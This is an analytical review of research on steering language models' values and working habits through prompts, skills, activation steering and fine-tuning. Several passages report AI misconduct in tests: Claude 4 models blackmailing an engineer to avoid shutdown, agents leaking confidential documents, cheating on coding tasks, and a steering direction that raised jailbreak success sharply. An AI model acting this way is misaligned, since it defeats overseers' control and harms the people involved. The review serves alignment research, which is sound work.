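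The long, explicit skill for GPT-5.4 ranks care first, followed by authority, purity, loyalty and fairness. It defines each value and gives rules for every conflict between them. For example, the agent should follow legitimate rules and documented workflows unless doing so would cause meaningful harm. A second file contains worked examples. The prompt version combines the same material into one text.

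The measure of success was how many of the five values ended up at exactly their target rank. The average was 1.3 with the prompt and 3.7 with the skill, taking the best harness for each model. Since a random order would put one value in the right place on average, 1.3 is a poor result. The results by model, including the unsteered rankings, look less uniform:

| Model | ReAct: no steering → prompt | Other harness: no steering → skill |
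|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 → 3 | 1 → 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 3 |

Sonnet's steered figures can be calculated from the averages and the other two models' results. On this measure, the skill did no better than the prompt for Sonnet, so its whole advantage over the prompt comes from GPT-5.4 and Kimi.

Counting exact ranks also gives no credit for partial success. The prompt moved care from fifth to second place for GPT-5.4, much closer to the target, but this did not raise the count. The scores for individual values give some support to the skill's advantage. Sonnet's target ranking put purity first, and its purity score stayed at 6.1 with the prompt but rose from 3.5 to 9.2 with the skill in Claude Code.

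Dong and colleagues conclude that skills steer agents more deeply than prompts do. But they tested prompts only in ReAct and skills only in other harnesses, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the skill from that of the harness. They also took the best of several harnesses for the skill, which gave it more chances to do well. Putting the same text in a prompt in Codex, or in a skill in a ReAct agent, would show which of the two matters. The more elaborate harnesses may bring the instructions back to the model's attention while it works, in which case timing would matter more than whether the text is called a skill.

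Whatever the cause, GPT-5.4's perfect result shows that an assigned ranking can control what an agent does over many steps, even when the task description doesn't mention a conflict. Mahajan and colleagues had less success with their ranking of 16 values, perhaps because it was longer and came with less guidance on particular conflicts.

The result is less informative about whether the ranking would carry over to other situations. The skill's stated scope is "Agent-ValueBench MFT08 cases" (MFT08 is the label for the moral foundations inventory), and its definitions were also used to write the tasks. A developer who writes only "put people's welfare first" may see a much smaller effect.

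### Changing how an agent works

When a model acts as an agent, values such as caution or respect for a user's wishes can show only in its working habits. In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured 23 such habits, including when an agent asks questions, whether it states its assumptions, and how it handles conflicting requirements. For example, when asked how to limit a child's tablet use, Claude asked which device the child had, while GPT gave instructions for several devices without asking.

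Eighteen models each did 86 everyday tasks three times. They could search the web, run code and question a simulated user, played by GPT-5.6 Sol. A model judge labelled each agent's behaviour on each habit. When at least two of three human annotators agreed on a label, the judge matched it in 84% of cases.

Song and colleagues also asked 14 of the models how they typically behave, with one multiple-choice question per habit. A model's usual answer matched its most common behaviour for 51% of habits on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. The match rate ranged from 35% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 70% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The questions were about exactly the behaviour that the researchers then observed, so a gap between broad traits and specific acts can't explain the mismatches. Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because many of the models behave alike and a guess based on what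 other models usually do might beat some of the self-reports.

The steering experiment used system prompt instructions, each a few sentences long, to request whichever form of a habit the model showed least often. It tested two Gemma 4 models, with 31 and 12 billion parameters. On average, the requested behaviour rose from 3.6% to 23.0% of labels for the larger model and from 3.3% to 21.5% for the smaller one. A few large changes account for most of the average rise, and the median increase was only 5.8 percentage points for the larger model and 8.1 for the smaller.

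| Requested behaviour | Gemma 4 31B, before → after | Gemma 4 12B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| depart from what the user asked for | 1.9% → 100.0% | 4.4% → 98.8% |
| decorate answers with symbols throughout | 16.5% → 98.4% | 3.2% → 96.5% |
| ask questions both before and after the first answer | 6.3% → 52.7% | 6.1% → 61.6% |
| search the web only after the first answer | 4.3% → 37.2% | 4.7% → 28.3% |
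| give sources for claims throughout | 4.1% → 6.6% | 3.2% → 8.5% |
| leave the central judgement open | 2.2% → 3.1% | 1.3% → 0.4% |

Some of the changes may be small because the agent had few chances to follow the instruction. One instruction told the agent to drop a requirement and restore it once the user complained, which is possible only if the simulated user complains. The percentages include tasks where the relevant situation never arose, so 100% was sometimes out of reach. That explanation doesn't fit the last row of the table, since nearly any substantive answer could leave its main judgement open.

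The test was also unusually hard because it targeted the least common form of each habit. Training often discourages these forms, such as claiming to have checked a result without showing the check. A developer who wants an agent to ask a few more questions might have more success, because that request is more ordinary.

The instructions also changed habits they didn't mention. Song and colleagues measured this with total variation distance, the share of labels that would have to change to turn one pattern of behaviour into the other. For the larger model, the distance averaged 0.29 on the targeted habit and 0.10 on the other 22. The smaller model's figures were almost the same. The untargeted change is about as large as the average difference between the Gemma models, which is about 0.09. Some of the untargeted change will be chance, because each steered agent did every task only once.

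The instruction to depart from the request had by far the widest effects, with an average distance of more than 0.5 on the other habits for both models. This is expected because an agent that does the wrong job will also search, plan and explain differently. A successful change in the targeted behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how contained the change is.

Fine-tuning had less effect than prompting. Song and colleagues trained the smaller Gemma model on trajectories from Claude Opus 5, whose habits were the least like Gemma's. On a scale where 1 means identical habits, Gemma's similarity to Opus was 0.604 before training and 0.601 or 0.607 afterwards, depending on the training method. The trained models had moved slightly away from the original Gemma, but not towards Opus. The training was meant to copy a whole working style from examples, so training aimed at a particular value may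 turn out differently.

### Five traits and one main effect

Activation steering can also have wider effects than intended. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) tried to steer five separate traits in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference. For each trait, Yap ran the model on pairs of prompts, one calling for a lot of the trait and the other for a little. Yap then trained a probe on sparse-autoencoder features to tell the two kinds apart, and converted the probe into a steering direction.

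The steered model worked on 50 agent scenarios, in which it could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user for help. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user. Moderate steering towards autonomy cut these questions from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. When Yap steered two and a half times as strongly, the model stopped using tools.

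All five directions made the model ask the user less often. Each direction also changed at least one other trait as much as, or more than, the trait it was meant to change. Yap concludes that the five traits mostly reduce to a single tendency to act independently instead of deferring to the user.

Yap's measures of the traits exaggerate this pattern. An agent counted as deferential if it asked the user at least one question and as autonomous otherwise, so the two scores had to move in opposite directions. An agent that did nothing therefore counted as autonomous. The persistence and risk directions had the largest effects on autonomy, but they mainly suppressed questions without replacing them with other actions. Under the best setting for risk, the model used no tools in 70% of scenarios.

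Steering towards deference made the model less deferential by this measure. The prompts for that trait described taking instructions literally, not challenging the user and holding back suggestions. A model that behaves that way might well ask fewer questions and get on with the task, so the steering may have worked as intended but been scored as a failure.

The evidence for a shared tendency is stronger for autonomy, tool use and deference, since all three directions significantly increased the number of tool calls other than questions. But the agent did different kinds of work under each direction. With the autonomy direction, 48% of tool calls ran code and 44% searched the web, while with the tool-use direction at its most effective strength, 88% were web searches. A developer who checked only whether the agent asked for permission would have missed this difference.

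Two of the directions came from the same layer and the same autoencoder, and the probes behind them were almost equally accurate. One direction steered tool use, but the other, for risk, never increased the agent's activity. The probes' accuracy showed that the model's activations contained information about each trait, but not that changing this information would change what the agent did. An auditor who finds an assigned value in a model's activations still needs to watch the agent work to learn whether that value affects its behavior.

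Steering towards autonomy had no detectable effect when Yap applied it only while the model was writing. It worked when applied only while the model was reading its input, although less well than when applied throughout. In this model, the decision to ask or act therefore seems to form before the first word of the response. This is only one model, with an unusual architecture, so the decision may form later in other agents.

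## Are values acted on more reliably when they are trained in?

Fine-tuning lasts longer than a prompt or activation steering, but the developer still has to choose what to train on. To make a model value equality, the developer could train it on statements of the value ("this model cares about treating people equally"), reasons for it, or examples of acting on it, such as a thousand budgets that favour the poorer school. The budgets would probably teach the model to write more budgets like them, but it is much less clear that they would change how it screens job applications.

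### Examples with and without reasons

Anthropic faced this choice after its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer at a fictional company to avoid a shutdown. Nearly all of their safety training had consisted of chats without tools, but in the test they worked as agents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compared several kinds of further training for Claude Sonnet 4. It measured the results in three honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, in this case by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

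The researchers started with about 10,000 transcripts in which the model faces a similar temptation and resists it. Training on these helped only a little. They then had the model write responses under a system prompt that asked for qualities such as transparency, and removed the prompt before training. In these transcripts, the model again resisted the temptation but also discussed the ethics of its situation. Finally, they tried ordinary chats in which a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around some oversight, while the model has no tools and nothing at stake.

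| Further training | Tokens (words or pieces of words) | Harmful choices in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 22% |
| resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| resisting them and discussing the ethics | 29 million | about 3% |
| the same, with more transcripts | 85 million | about 1% |
| advising users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data looked least like the test and worked with the least text. In a broader automated audit, the model trained on it also misbehaved less than the models trained on honeypots. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on imitation honeypots, has a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaves more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very unlike those honeypots. The two models differ in many other ways, so the audit is better evidence.

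Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The model resists in both sets of honeypot transcripts, so that decision can't explain the drop from 15% to 3%. But the transcripts differ in more than their reasons. In one that discusses the ethics, the model also plans to document the situation and raise it through proper channels, which is better conduct than ignoring the bait. The advice data has the same ambiguity. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate of harmful choices was 19%. The rewriting could have improved the advice as well as the reasoning behind it.

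Varying the training situations also helped. The researchers added descriptions of tools that the model never needed to chats containing harmful requests. Training on this mixture improved honeypot scores somewhat faster than training on the plain chats alone, even though the users' requests were identical.

### Documents that describe a character

A developer can also train a model to predict documents about itself instead of conversations. Kutasov and colleagues generated articles about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, then trained a model on them before general chat training. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't written about blackmail, and many showed an AI handling a difficult conversation. They also explained why the characters acted as they did, so this training combined statements of values with reasons for them.

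The same experiments provide some direct evidence of steering transfer. The models were trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents, and those that gave better answers to open-ended questions about their values also did better on the blackmail test. This correlation doesn't mean that the stated values caused the restraint.

The values seem to attach to a character named Claude, and the model doesn't always identify with that character. After document training, models answered "what does Claude think" differently from "what do you think", and the difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in a sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI another name. An auditor who asked only about Claude's values could get an accurate description of the intended character that poorly predicts the model's behaviour.

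OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports much less success with training on documents. Midtraining is a stage between a model's initial training on general text and its later, more specialised training. The researchers gave one model 230,000 documents about AIs choosing well, gave another the same number about AIs choosing badly, and gave a third neither set. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

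On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. On chat tests, the two models trained on documents usually performed similarly, and both did at least as well as the model trained without them. On agent tests, which checked for behavior such as secretly breaking rules and cheating on impossible coding tasks, the models' average scores didn't differ significantly. A developer who checked only the multiple-choice answers would have expected a benefit that didn't appear in the agent tests.

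A lack of reasons can't explain this failure, because OpenAI's documents also gave the AI's reasons for avoiding the alternative. However, they described various fictional AIs, while Anthropic's described Claude's character in detail. Anthropic also tested whether the benefit survived further training, but that training targeted harmlessness, which might have reinforced the benefit. The results disagree less than they seem to, because OpenAI's good examples did help on blackmail, one of the two chat tests where its two sets of documents had clearly different effects.

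### Traits that appear only after later training

Documents can also affect a model in ways that tests don't detect at the time. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave two models documents about invented characters who each had two unrelated traits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. With the documents alone, the models barely showed either trait. The researchers then trained them on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the first trait, such as the rubber-duck style. After this training, the second trait appeared in 23% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and character. Models trained on the same examples without the documents never showed the second trait.

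The examples had to match the character for the second trait to appear often. When Qwen3.5-9B learned a different trait in place of the first, such as explaining science like a teacher, it showed the second trait in at most 10% of responses. Prompting for the first trait had a similar effect to training on it, and brought out the second trait about half the time.

This suggests that a model learns from documents which traits go together, and that examples lead it to act as the character the documents described. This may partly explain why document training followed by chat training worked for Claude. However, Hahm and colleagues mostly measured the second trait by asking the model direct questions, such as ones about its favourite tree or its goals, and the answers are stated opinions. Only Ducky's advice about friendships comes close to a downstream choice, and none of the tests involved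 an agent.

### Describing caution or demonstrating it

Risk preferences make the comparison between descriptions and examples easier to score, because a formula can fix the right choice. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wanted models to be cautious with money and other resources. They were following a proposal that a cautious AI with bad goals might accept a modest payment to cooperate, where a bolder one would gamble on rebelling. Their target assigns an amount of *x* dollars the utility

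*u*(*x*) = −*e*^(−0.01*x*)

A coin flip for $100 has an average utility of −(0.5 × *e*⁻¹ + 0.5) = −0.684, the same as a sure $38, so the model should prefer a sure $40 to the coin flip. By the same calculation, a 75% chance of $600 is worth about $138, so the model should choose it over a sure $5 and would fail if it avoided every gamble.

The researchers wrote twelve constitutions with lines such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". They tested each one as a system prompt and also distilled it into the model's weights. In distillation, the model responds to open-ended decisions without the constitution, while a frozen copy with the constitution in its prompt computes how likely it would have been to write the same words. Training then moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. The main test uses menus of options with numerical probabilities, and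 none of the training decisions took that form. Three rival methods were trained on correct choices from such menus.

All four models, two from the Qwen family and two from Gemma, became cautious when the constitution was in the prompt. After distillation, the Gemma models behaved almost as cautiously without it. The Qwen models gained much less caution from distillation, so a prompt's effect on a model is a poor guide to how much of that effect training will preserve.

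Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format of the decisions in four ways: they placed a choice inside a longer task, required a tool call, replaced numbers with words such as "likely", or removed the menu. Across these changes, the best distilled versions of the two Qwen models averaged 90% and 95% correct, and each did better than the same model with the constitution in its prompt. The Qwen models trained on worked choices averaged 46% to 57%. Without a menu, models trained on worked choices often reused the template from their training and put the whole budget on the gamble.

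On Gemma, though, the models trained on examples did as well as the distilled ones or better. The Qwen percentages are for the best of twelve constitutions, which is more favourable than testing one chosen in advance. The larger distilled Gemma model was too cautious on every item in a test of gambles close to the point of indifference. All four models also came to favour short-term rewards more, which nobody had intended.

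Statements of identity in the constitution, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better on all four models than procedures beginning "Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control". Adding worked examples of gambles usually made the results worse. Procedures and examples may tie the preference too closely to particular situations, even though a developer might expect them to be clearer.

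Training directly on choices can still hit a target very precisely when the task stays the same. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose between two investment portfolios by answering A or B. They scored a portfolio with expected return *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, both in percent, as

*V* = *μ* − *β*(*σ*² + *μ*²)

where a larger *β* means more caution. Take a portfolio that returns 8% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another that returns 12% with a standard deviation of 40%. At *β* = 0.0045 they score 7.3 and 4.2, so the model should pick the safer one. At *β* = 0.0001 they score 8.0 and 11.8, and it should pick the riskier one.

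After the models were trained towards these two values of *β*, their choices on unseen menus implied values of 0.00456 and 0.000087. Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95% intervals, but by their own standard errors both lie just outside. The misses are small in practice. Even the more cautious target was about half the original model's *β* of 0.009, so both versions learned to take more risk than the original.

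The unseen menus had new numbers but the same one-letter question. The model's choices on them show that it learned a rule and didn't just memorise answers, but they don't show that the rule carries over to other tasks.

### Examples that carry a belief

Training on examples can affect a model beyond the format of those examples. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on about 340 brief reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Every reaction in a set came from the viewpoint of someone with the same belief about themselves. The six beliefs formed three opposed pairs: incapable or capable, worthless or worthy, and unlovable or lovable. The experiment tests whether examples can teach something more general than their content, although these beliefs are not values.

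On a forced-choice questionnaire, the models picked the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often after training, on kinds of questions the training hadn't covered. The researchers also compared the behaviour of models trained on opposite beliefs, using five sets of models. Those trained on "incapable" reactions answered "I don't know" to factual questions 7 to 16 points more often than those trained on "capable" ones. When that option wasn't available, both versions answered about equally many questions correctly, so the "incapable" models hadn't lost the knowledge. Models trained on "worthless" reactions were less likely to state a need of their own. Training on the third pair, unlovable and lovable, had no clear effect on behaviour.

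Those two predictions held in all five sets, but the researchers took 17 behavioural measures in total. Several of these followed the general mood of the training rather than the particular belief, and in one, contrary to the prediction, models with positive beliefs accepted unfavourable divisions more often. The questionnaire made the effect of training look more uniform than it was, because all six beliefs raised the matching answers to some degree but only two of the three pairs had clear counterparts in behaviour.

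Wu and colleagues also varied how they presented the same sentences. In Llama-3.1-8B, stated opinions on the questionnaire shifted by 22 points when the model practised the reactions as its own replies and by 11 points when it read them as examples on a therapy worksheet.

However, training wasn't necessary for most of the behavioural effects. Putting the belief in a prompt reproduced them in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. In the other two, both with Qwen3-8B, only fine-tuning worked. The main advantage of training here was that the belief remained after the original system prompt was removed, although the questionnaire shift then fell to 44–88% of its original size.

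### The same rules with different reasons

Unlike these comparisons, a test of Model Spec Midtraining held a set of rules fixed and changed only the reason for following them. The method, by Li and colleagues, trains a model on documents about its specification. According to the summary in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), models that learned the values behind their rules were less likely to reinterpret those rules as an excuse for breaking them.

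Khursheed and colleagues ran a similar comparison on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and found little benefit. They wrote three constitutions with the same five rules: avoid serious harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer six particular cheeses. They gave no reasons for the rules in the first constitution. In the second, they wrote that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them. In the third, they derived the other four rules from the aim of serving America. For example, the model should be honest because reliable AI helps America compete. They trained each model on documents about its constitution, then on example answers, and finally with reinforcement learning that rewarded answers for following the rules.

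After training, all three models nearly always chose the listed cheese and the American company, which the original model rarely did. Some questions asked for advice, such as whether a user's business should go with IBM or Fujitsu, so the training changed recommendations as well as stated tastes. When asked why, the models whose constitutions included reasons usually gave those reasons.

Behaviour in agent scenarios didn't show a matching improvement. The original model took harmful actions in 2.4% of runs. The rate was 3.7% for the model whose rules served America, 6.5% for the one with bare rules and 9.6% for the one with assigned rules. Only the last two were reliably worse than the original. The researchers trained with each constitution only once, so the differences between the three could be due to chance, and their order is only tentative evidence that a substantive reason helps.

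The preferences were about cheese and companies, while nearly all the harmful actions consisted of sending confidential documents to an outsider, so these figures don't show a strong preference failing to produce action. The harm rule names weapons, violence, abuse and crimes that injure people, and it isn't clear that it covers leaking a company's technical plans. Training helped where the rule clearly applied. The original model gave harmful answers to 8.1% of dangerous requests disguised as mathematics problems, and the trained models did so for at most 1.4%.

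The training may also have made the models less likely to consult the policy that had stopped the leaks. In the published excerpts, the original model refuses to forward the documents because doing so might violate policy. When Khursheed and colleagues prepared the example answers, they discarded those whose reasoning relied on the model's built-in policy instead of the new constitution. The filter's effect is a guess, and repeating the training without the filter would test it.

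In later experiments that rewarded breaking the rules, all the models learned to break them, whatever reasons they had been taught. Some effects of the character training persisted in other tasks.

The results don't rule out Anthropic's finding about reasons. "Be honest, because it helps America win" gives a model little guidance in a case the rules don't mention, unless America has something to gain. The advice data for Claude explained why an action was right in a particular dilemma. Reasons like that may apply better to new cases because they identify who is affected and what they could lose.

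### Which other values change

Training on one value can also alter others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured this by fine-tuning four models separately on each of 49 values from Anthropic's constitution. They used two methods, training either on good responses or on pairs of better and worse responses. They scored each trained model's actions on 66 values in ConflictScope's value-conflict scenarios.

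Their measure is the share of the gap to a perfect score of 1 that training closes. If a model scores 0.60 for privacy before it trains on honesty and 0.80 afterwards, training has closed half of the gap, so the measure is 0.5. If privacy falls instead, the measure is negative and gives the share of the original 0.60 that was lost. Training consistently moved models towards the chosen value, although the tests were written scenarios, not agent tasks.

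The measured effects on other values were almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how similar the values' descriptions were. They correlated at 0.45 with the similarity between the activations a model produces when it acts on each value. The highest possible correlation for any similarity measure was about 0.89.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to predict side effects from the definitions of values, as researchers might with the Schwartz circle. Liu and colleagues didn't test the circle, which is based on people's ratings of values, not the wording of descriptions. But a developer who trains a model to value equality can't assume that fairness will rise because it sounds similar, or that privacy won't change because it sounds different. Even comparing activations leaves most of the side effects unexplained, so the developer would have to measure them after training.

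## Can a model know how to apply a value without adopting it?

When steering changes a model's stated opinions but not its choices, the model may be unable to identify which action fits the value, or it may be able to but still choose for other reasons.

A model knows how to apply a value if it can pick out the action the value calls for, but it has adopted the value only if the value governs its choices when nobody asks about it. Adoption in this sense is a pattern of behaviour, so a model can adopt a value without wanting or feeling anything.

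Cognitive scientists make a related distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she doesn't understand the wording of the question. The wording prevents her from showing what she can do, whereas a model that hasn't adopted a value may be able to pick the right action but have no reason to.

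### Four combinations

Suppose a developer has steered a model towards equality, and a school district asks the model to divide $40,000 of budget cuts between a well-off school and a poor one. The developer thinks equality calls for sparing the poor school.

| | What the model does | Agrees with equality on a questionnaire | Budget moves towards the poor school | Identifies the fairer budget when asked |
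|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows and adopts | spares the poor school without a reminder | yes | yes | yes |
| Knows but doesn't adopt | repeats last year's split | probably | no | yes |
| Adopts but doesn't know | switches to cutting each school by $20,000, which costs the poor school a larger share of its funds | yes | no | no |
| Neither | repeats last year's split | perhaps | no | no |

The questionnaire can't separate these four cases, because a model can agree that equality matters without knowing what equality requires or acting on it. A behavioural test that records only the poor school's share passes the model that both knows how to apply the value and adopts it, but fails the other three. It could also pass a model that does neither if last year's split happened to favour the poor school, which is another reason to compare with a baseline.

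A model that has adopted a value it can't apply is the easiest to misjudge. Its budgets change, possibly for the worse, which would give a negative *T*. One way to recognise such a model is to give it a better explanation of what equality requires, without telling it to apply that explanation. If its budgets then improve, the model was missing a skill. Otherwise, ignorance is a less likely explanation.

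### Selecting an action and playing a person

Huang and colleagues tried to separate knowing how to apply a value from adopting it, using the four-option advice questions in VALACT-15K. For each question, they randomly picked one of the four values behind the options as the target and gave that value to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen-2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 under two kinds of instruction.

In the selection condition, the model had to choose the action that best reflects the value. In the adoption condition, it had to impersonate someone who strongly holds the value and choose as that person would. Both prompts included the value's name, its definition and descriptions from the PVQ-40. Huang and colleagues used five wordings of each prompt.

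Selection accuracy averaged 88.7%, where guessing would give 25%. It was lowest for benevolence and achievement, at about 83.5%. Two experts who tried 50 of the questions averaged 91.3%, so the models were close to the best score possible with these labels. However, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 had an advantage because they had written the actions.

Accuracy was lower in the adoption condition. Gemini had the largest drop, averaging 3.9 percentage points across the values and reaching 6.6 for achievement. Among questions that a model had answered correctly in the selection condition, the drops reached 10 points. Huang and colleagues call this "role-play resistance" and describe the models as knowing what to do but being unwilling to do it.

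The 10-point figure is less striking than it looks because the comparison keeps only the questions a model got right. This sets its selection accuracy to 100%, so the second score can only stay level or fall. Suppose a model scores 88.7% in both conditions, but 5% of the questions go from right to wrong and another 5% go from wrong to right. Its accuracy on the questions it first got right is now 83.7 / 88.7, or 94.4%, which is a drop of 5.6 points even though its overall accuracy did not change.

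The unrestricted drop doesn't have this problem. Gemini's is probably too large to come from the wording alone, since accuracy typically varied by only about 2% between wordings of the same instruction. But the drop is small: no model lost more than Gemini on average, so the four models together must have chosen the intended action at least about 85% of the time while playing the person.

*Too Good to be Bad* (2025) offers some independent support for resistance. It had models play characters ranging from moral paragons to villains, and found that the less moral the character, the less faithfully the models played it. Models with strong safety training did particularly badly as villains. But Gemini's largest drop was for achievement, a value that has little to do with villainy. If safety training were the cause, one would expect the drops to be concentrated in values such as power.

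The models may also have played the person realistically. Someone who prizes achievement also cares about friends, ethics and rest. In VALACT-15K's example about a father introducing his son to a new girlfriend, a mother who values power might still propose a calm meeting instead of insisting on her rights. The dataset would count that choice as an error. The prompts weaken this explanation, because one tells the model to put the value above others and another tells it to ignore general ethics. A useful check would be to ask people who hold a value strongly what they would choose, and score the models against their answers.

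Role-play may also just be a less effective way to elicit what a model knows. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. In one condition the models answered as if they were from a given country, and in another they predicted how someone from that country would answer. Prediction brought GPT-5.4's answers closer to those of real respondents by 0.073 on a scale from 0 to 1, and role-play by only 0.031. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B also did better at prediction, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did equally well at both. Unwillingness probably doesn't explain the difference, because nationality isn't a value that a model might refuse to hold. A model speaking in the first person may mix some of its usual answers into the role.

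I find no way to choose between these explanations from accuracy alone.

They also don't test whether the model has adopted the value, because both kinds of prompt name the value and ask for an action that fits it. A model that never applied the value without being asked could score perfectly in both conditions.

### Earlier and later tests

Before VALACT-15K, Ren, Ye and colleagues (2024) tried to measure models' values separately from the models' understanding of values. Their paper, *ValueBench*, drew on 44 psychological questionnaires covering 453 values and traits. To measure which values a model favours (its orientation), they turned questionnaire statements into requests for advice, and GPT-4 Turbo rated how far each free-form reply leaned towards yes. To measure understanding, they had six models identify related values, name the value behind a statement, and write statements expressing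 a value.

The models were about equally good at naming values. Their first guess was right 66% to 70% of the time, and one of their first three guesses was right 79% to 85% of the time. Scores for identifying related values depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo's F1 score fell from 86 to 66 when the prompt described the same relationships differently, so a test of understanding can be as sensitive to wording as a questionnaire. *ValueBench* used different tasks for orientation and understanding, and it assigned no values, so it couldn't show whether a model fails to act on a value it understands.

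*ValueDCG* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) divided understanding into "know what" and "know why". Four Llama models first judged whether a text expressed a value. They then received the correct label and had to explain it, rewrite the text to express the opposite value, and rebut another reading. GPT-4o graded these explanations. The score is the gap between the two abilities, and a smaller gap is supposed to mean better understanding.

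Zhang and colleagues concluded that understanding declines as models grow because Llama-2-70B had a larger gap score than Llama-2-7B, even though it did better at both judging (51.5 against 45.3) and explaining (71.8 against 67.2). They also warn that the two scales aren't comparable, which makes the gap hard to interpret.

In *ValueDCG*, Llama-2-70B judged only 14.3% of texts about security correctly, while guessing among the three labels would get about a third right. Yet its explanations scored 70.0, so it could write good justifications for labels it would mostly have rejected. A fluent explanation of a value is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise what the value calls for. Neither the judgements nor the explanations test whether the model has adopted the value.

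Newer tests compare a model's judgement about a situation with what it does in that situation. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), a model first rates whether advice to a particular user should encourage or discourage each Schwartz value, and then writes the advice. A gap between the ratings and the advice remained even when the model reasoned in four steps before writing. *GYROval* (2026) uses 224 scenarios to measure the cultural values of twenty models and how much an assigned role changes their choices.

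*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and Avula, 2025) tests whether models can infer a value that nobody names. It showed nine models the choices of a user who always preferred options that avoided harm and used formal language to options that served justice and used informal language. The models then had to predict the user's choice when the option that avoided harm was informal and the option that served justice was formal. They predicted the option that avoided harm only 30% of the time on average, and every model did so less often than chance. The examples fit a user who cares about formality just as well, so this may not be a mistake. But steering with examples carries a risk, because a model that can apply a named value may still learn something else from a thousand example budgets.

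### Evidence from inside the model

Adoption would be more plausible if a prompted value worked the same way inside a model as the values it shows by default. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked for such an overlap in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, mainly in three small Qwen and Llama models. They collected replies to real user queries, with and without a prompt to prioritise a value. For each value, they contrasted the replies that expressed it with those that didn't to get one steering direction for unprompted expression and one for prompted expression.

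The two directions partly overlapped. The shared parts for the ten values formed a pattern resembling Schwartz's circle, which suggests that these parts carry some of the values' meaning. Han and colleagues then removed the overlap from each direction and used the remainder to steer Qwen2.5-7B on the PVQ.

| Direction used for steering | Average rise on the six-point questionnaire | Average rise in free-form answers, scored 0 to 10 |
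|---|---|---|
| own | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| prompted | 2.21 | 1.04 |
| own, without the overlap | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| prompted, without the overlap | 1.62 | 0.52 |

On the questionnaire, the part found only in the prompted direction had more than three times the effect of the part found only in the model's own direction. In free-form answers, the two had about equally strong effects. The part specific to prompting may therefore help the model choose the expected questionnaire answers more than it changes what the model writes.

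Much of that addition seems to be a general tendency to follow instructions. Han and colleagues subtracted the own direction from the prompted direction for each of the ten values and found that the differences pointed in similar directions. Steering along their average made models more likely to obey system prompts that encouraged harmful answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of such attacks on one benchmark rose from 13.3% to 97.2%, although the task was unrelated to the ten values.

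The parts of the network specific to the model's own values responded to situations where nobody had named the value, such as personal projects and overcoming setbacks for achievement. The parts specific to prompted values responded more to obvious keywords, such as "threat" for security. This fits the distinction between adopting a value and following an instruction about it, but the method may exaggerate the contrast. Replies that express achievement without a prompt probably come more often from questions about work, so the direction for the model's own achievement value may partly represent that topic.

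Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found more sign of shared mechanisms. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks and calculated how strongly each model preferred each task. Using data only from the default assistant, they trained a probe to predict those preferences from the model's activations. They then applied the probe while Gemma played six other characters.

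The hardest case was an evil character who enjoys causing harm. Its preferences correlated with the default assistant's at −0.146, so a probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences should have correlated with the evil character's at about the same level. The probe's predictions instead correlated with the evil character's preferences at 0.243, and the probe also beat the equivalent baseline for all the other characters. The evil character therefore seems to use some of the same internal signal for "preferred" as the default assistant, but for different tasks. The overlap is partial, since a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only 6% of the variation.

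The signal also affected choices. When Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to the text of one task and subtracted it from the other, the characters' average rate of choosing the first task ranged from about 5% at one extreme of steering to about 95% at the other. They could also make the evil character choose harmless tasks, which is hard to explain if the direction only represents obedience to the persona prompt.

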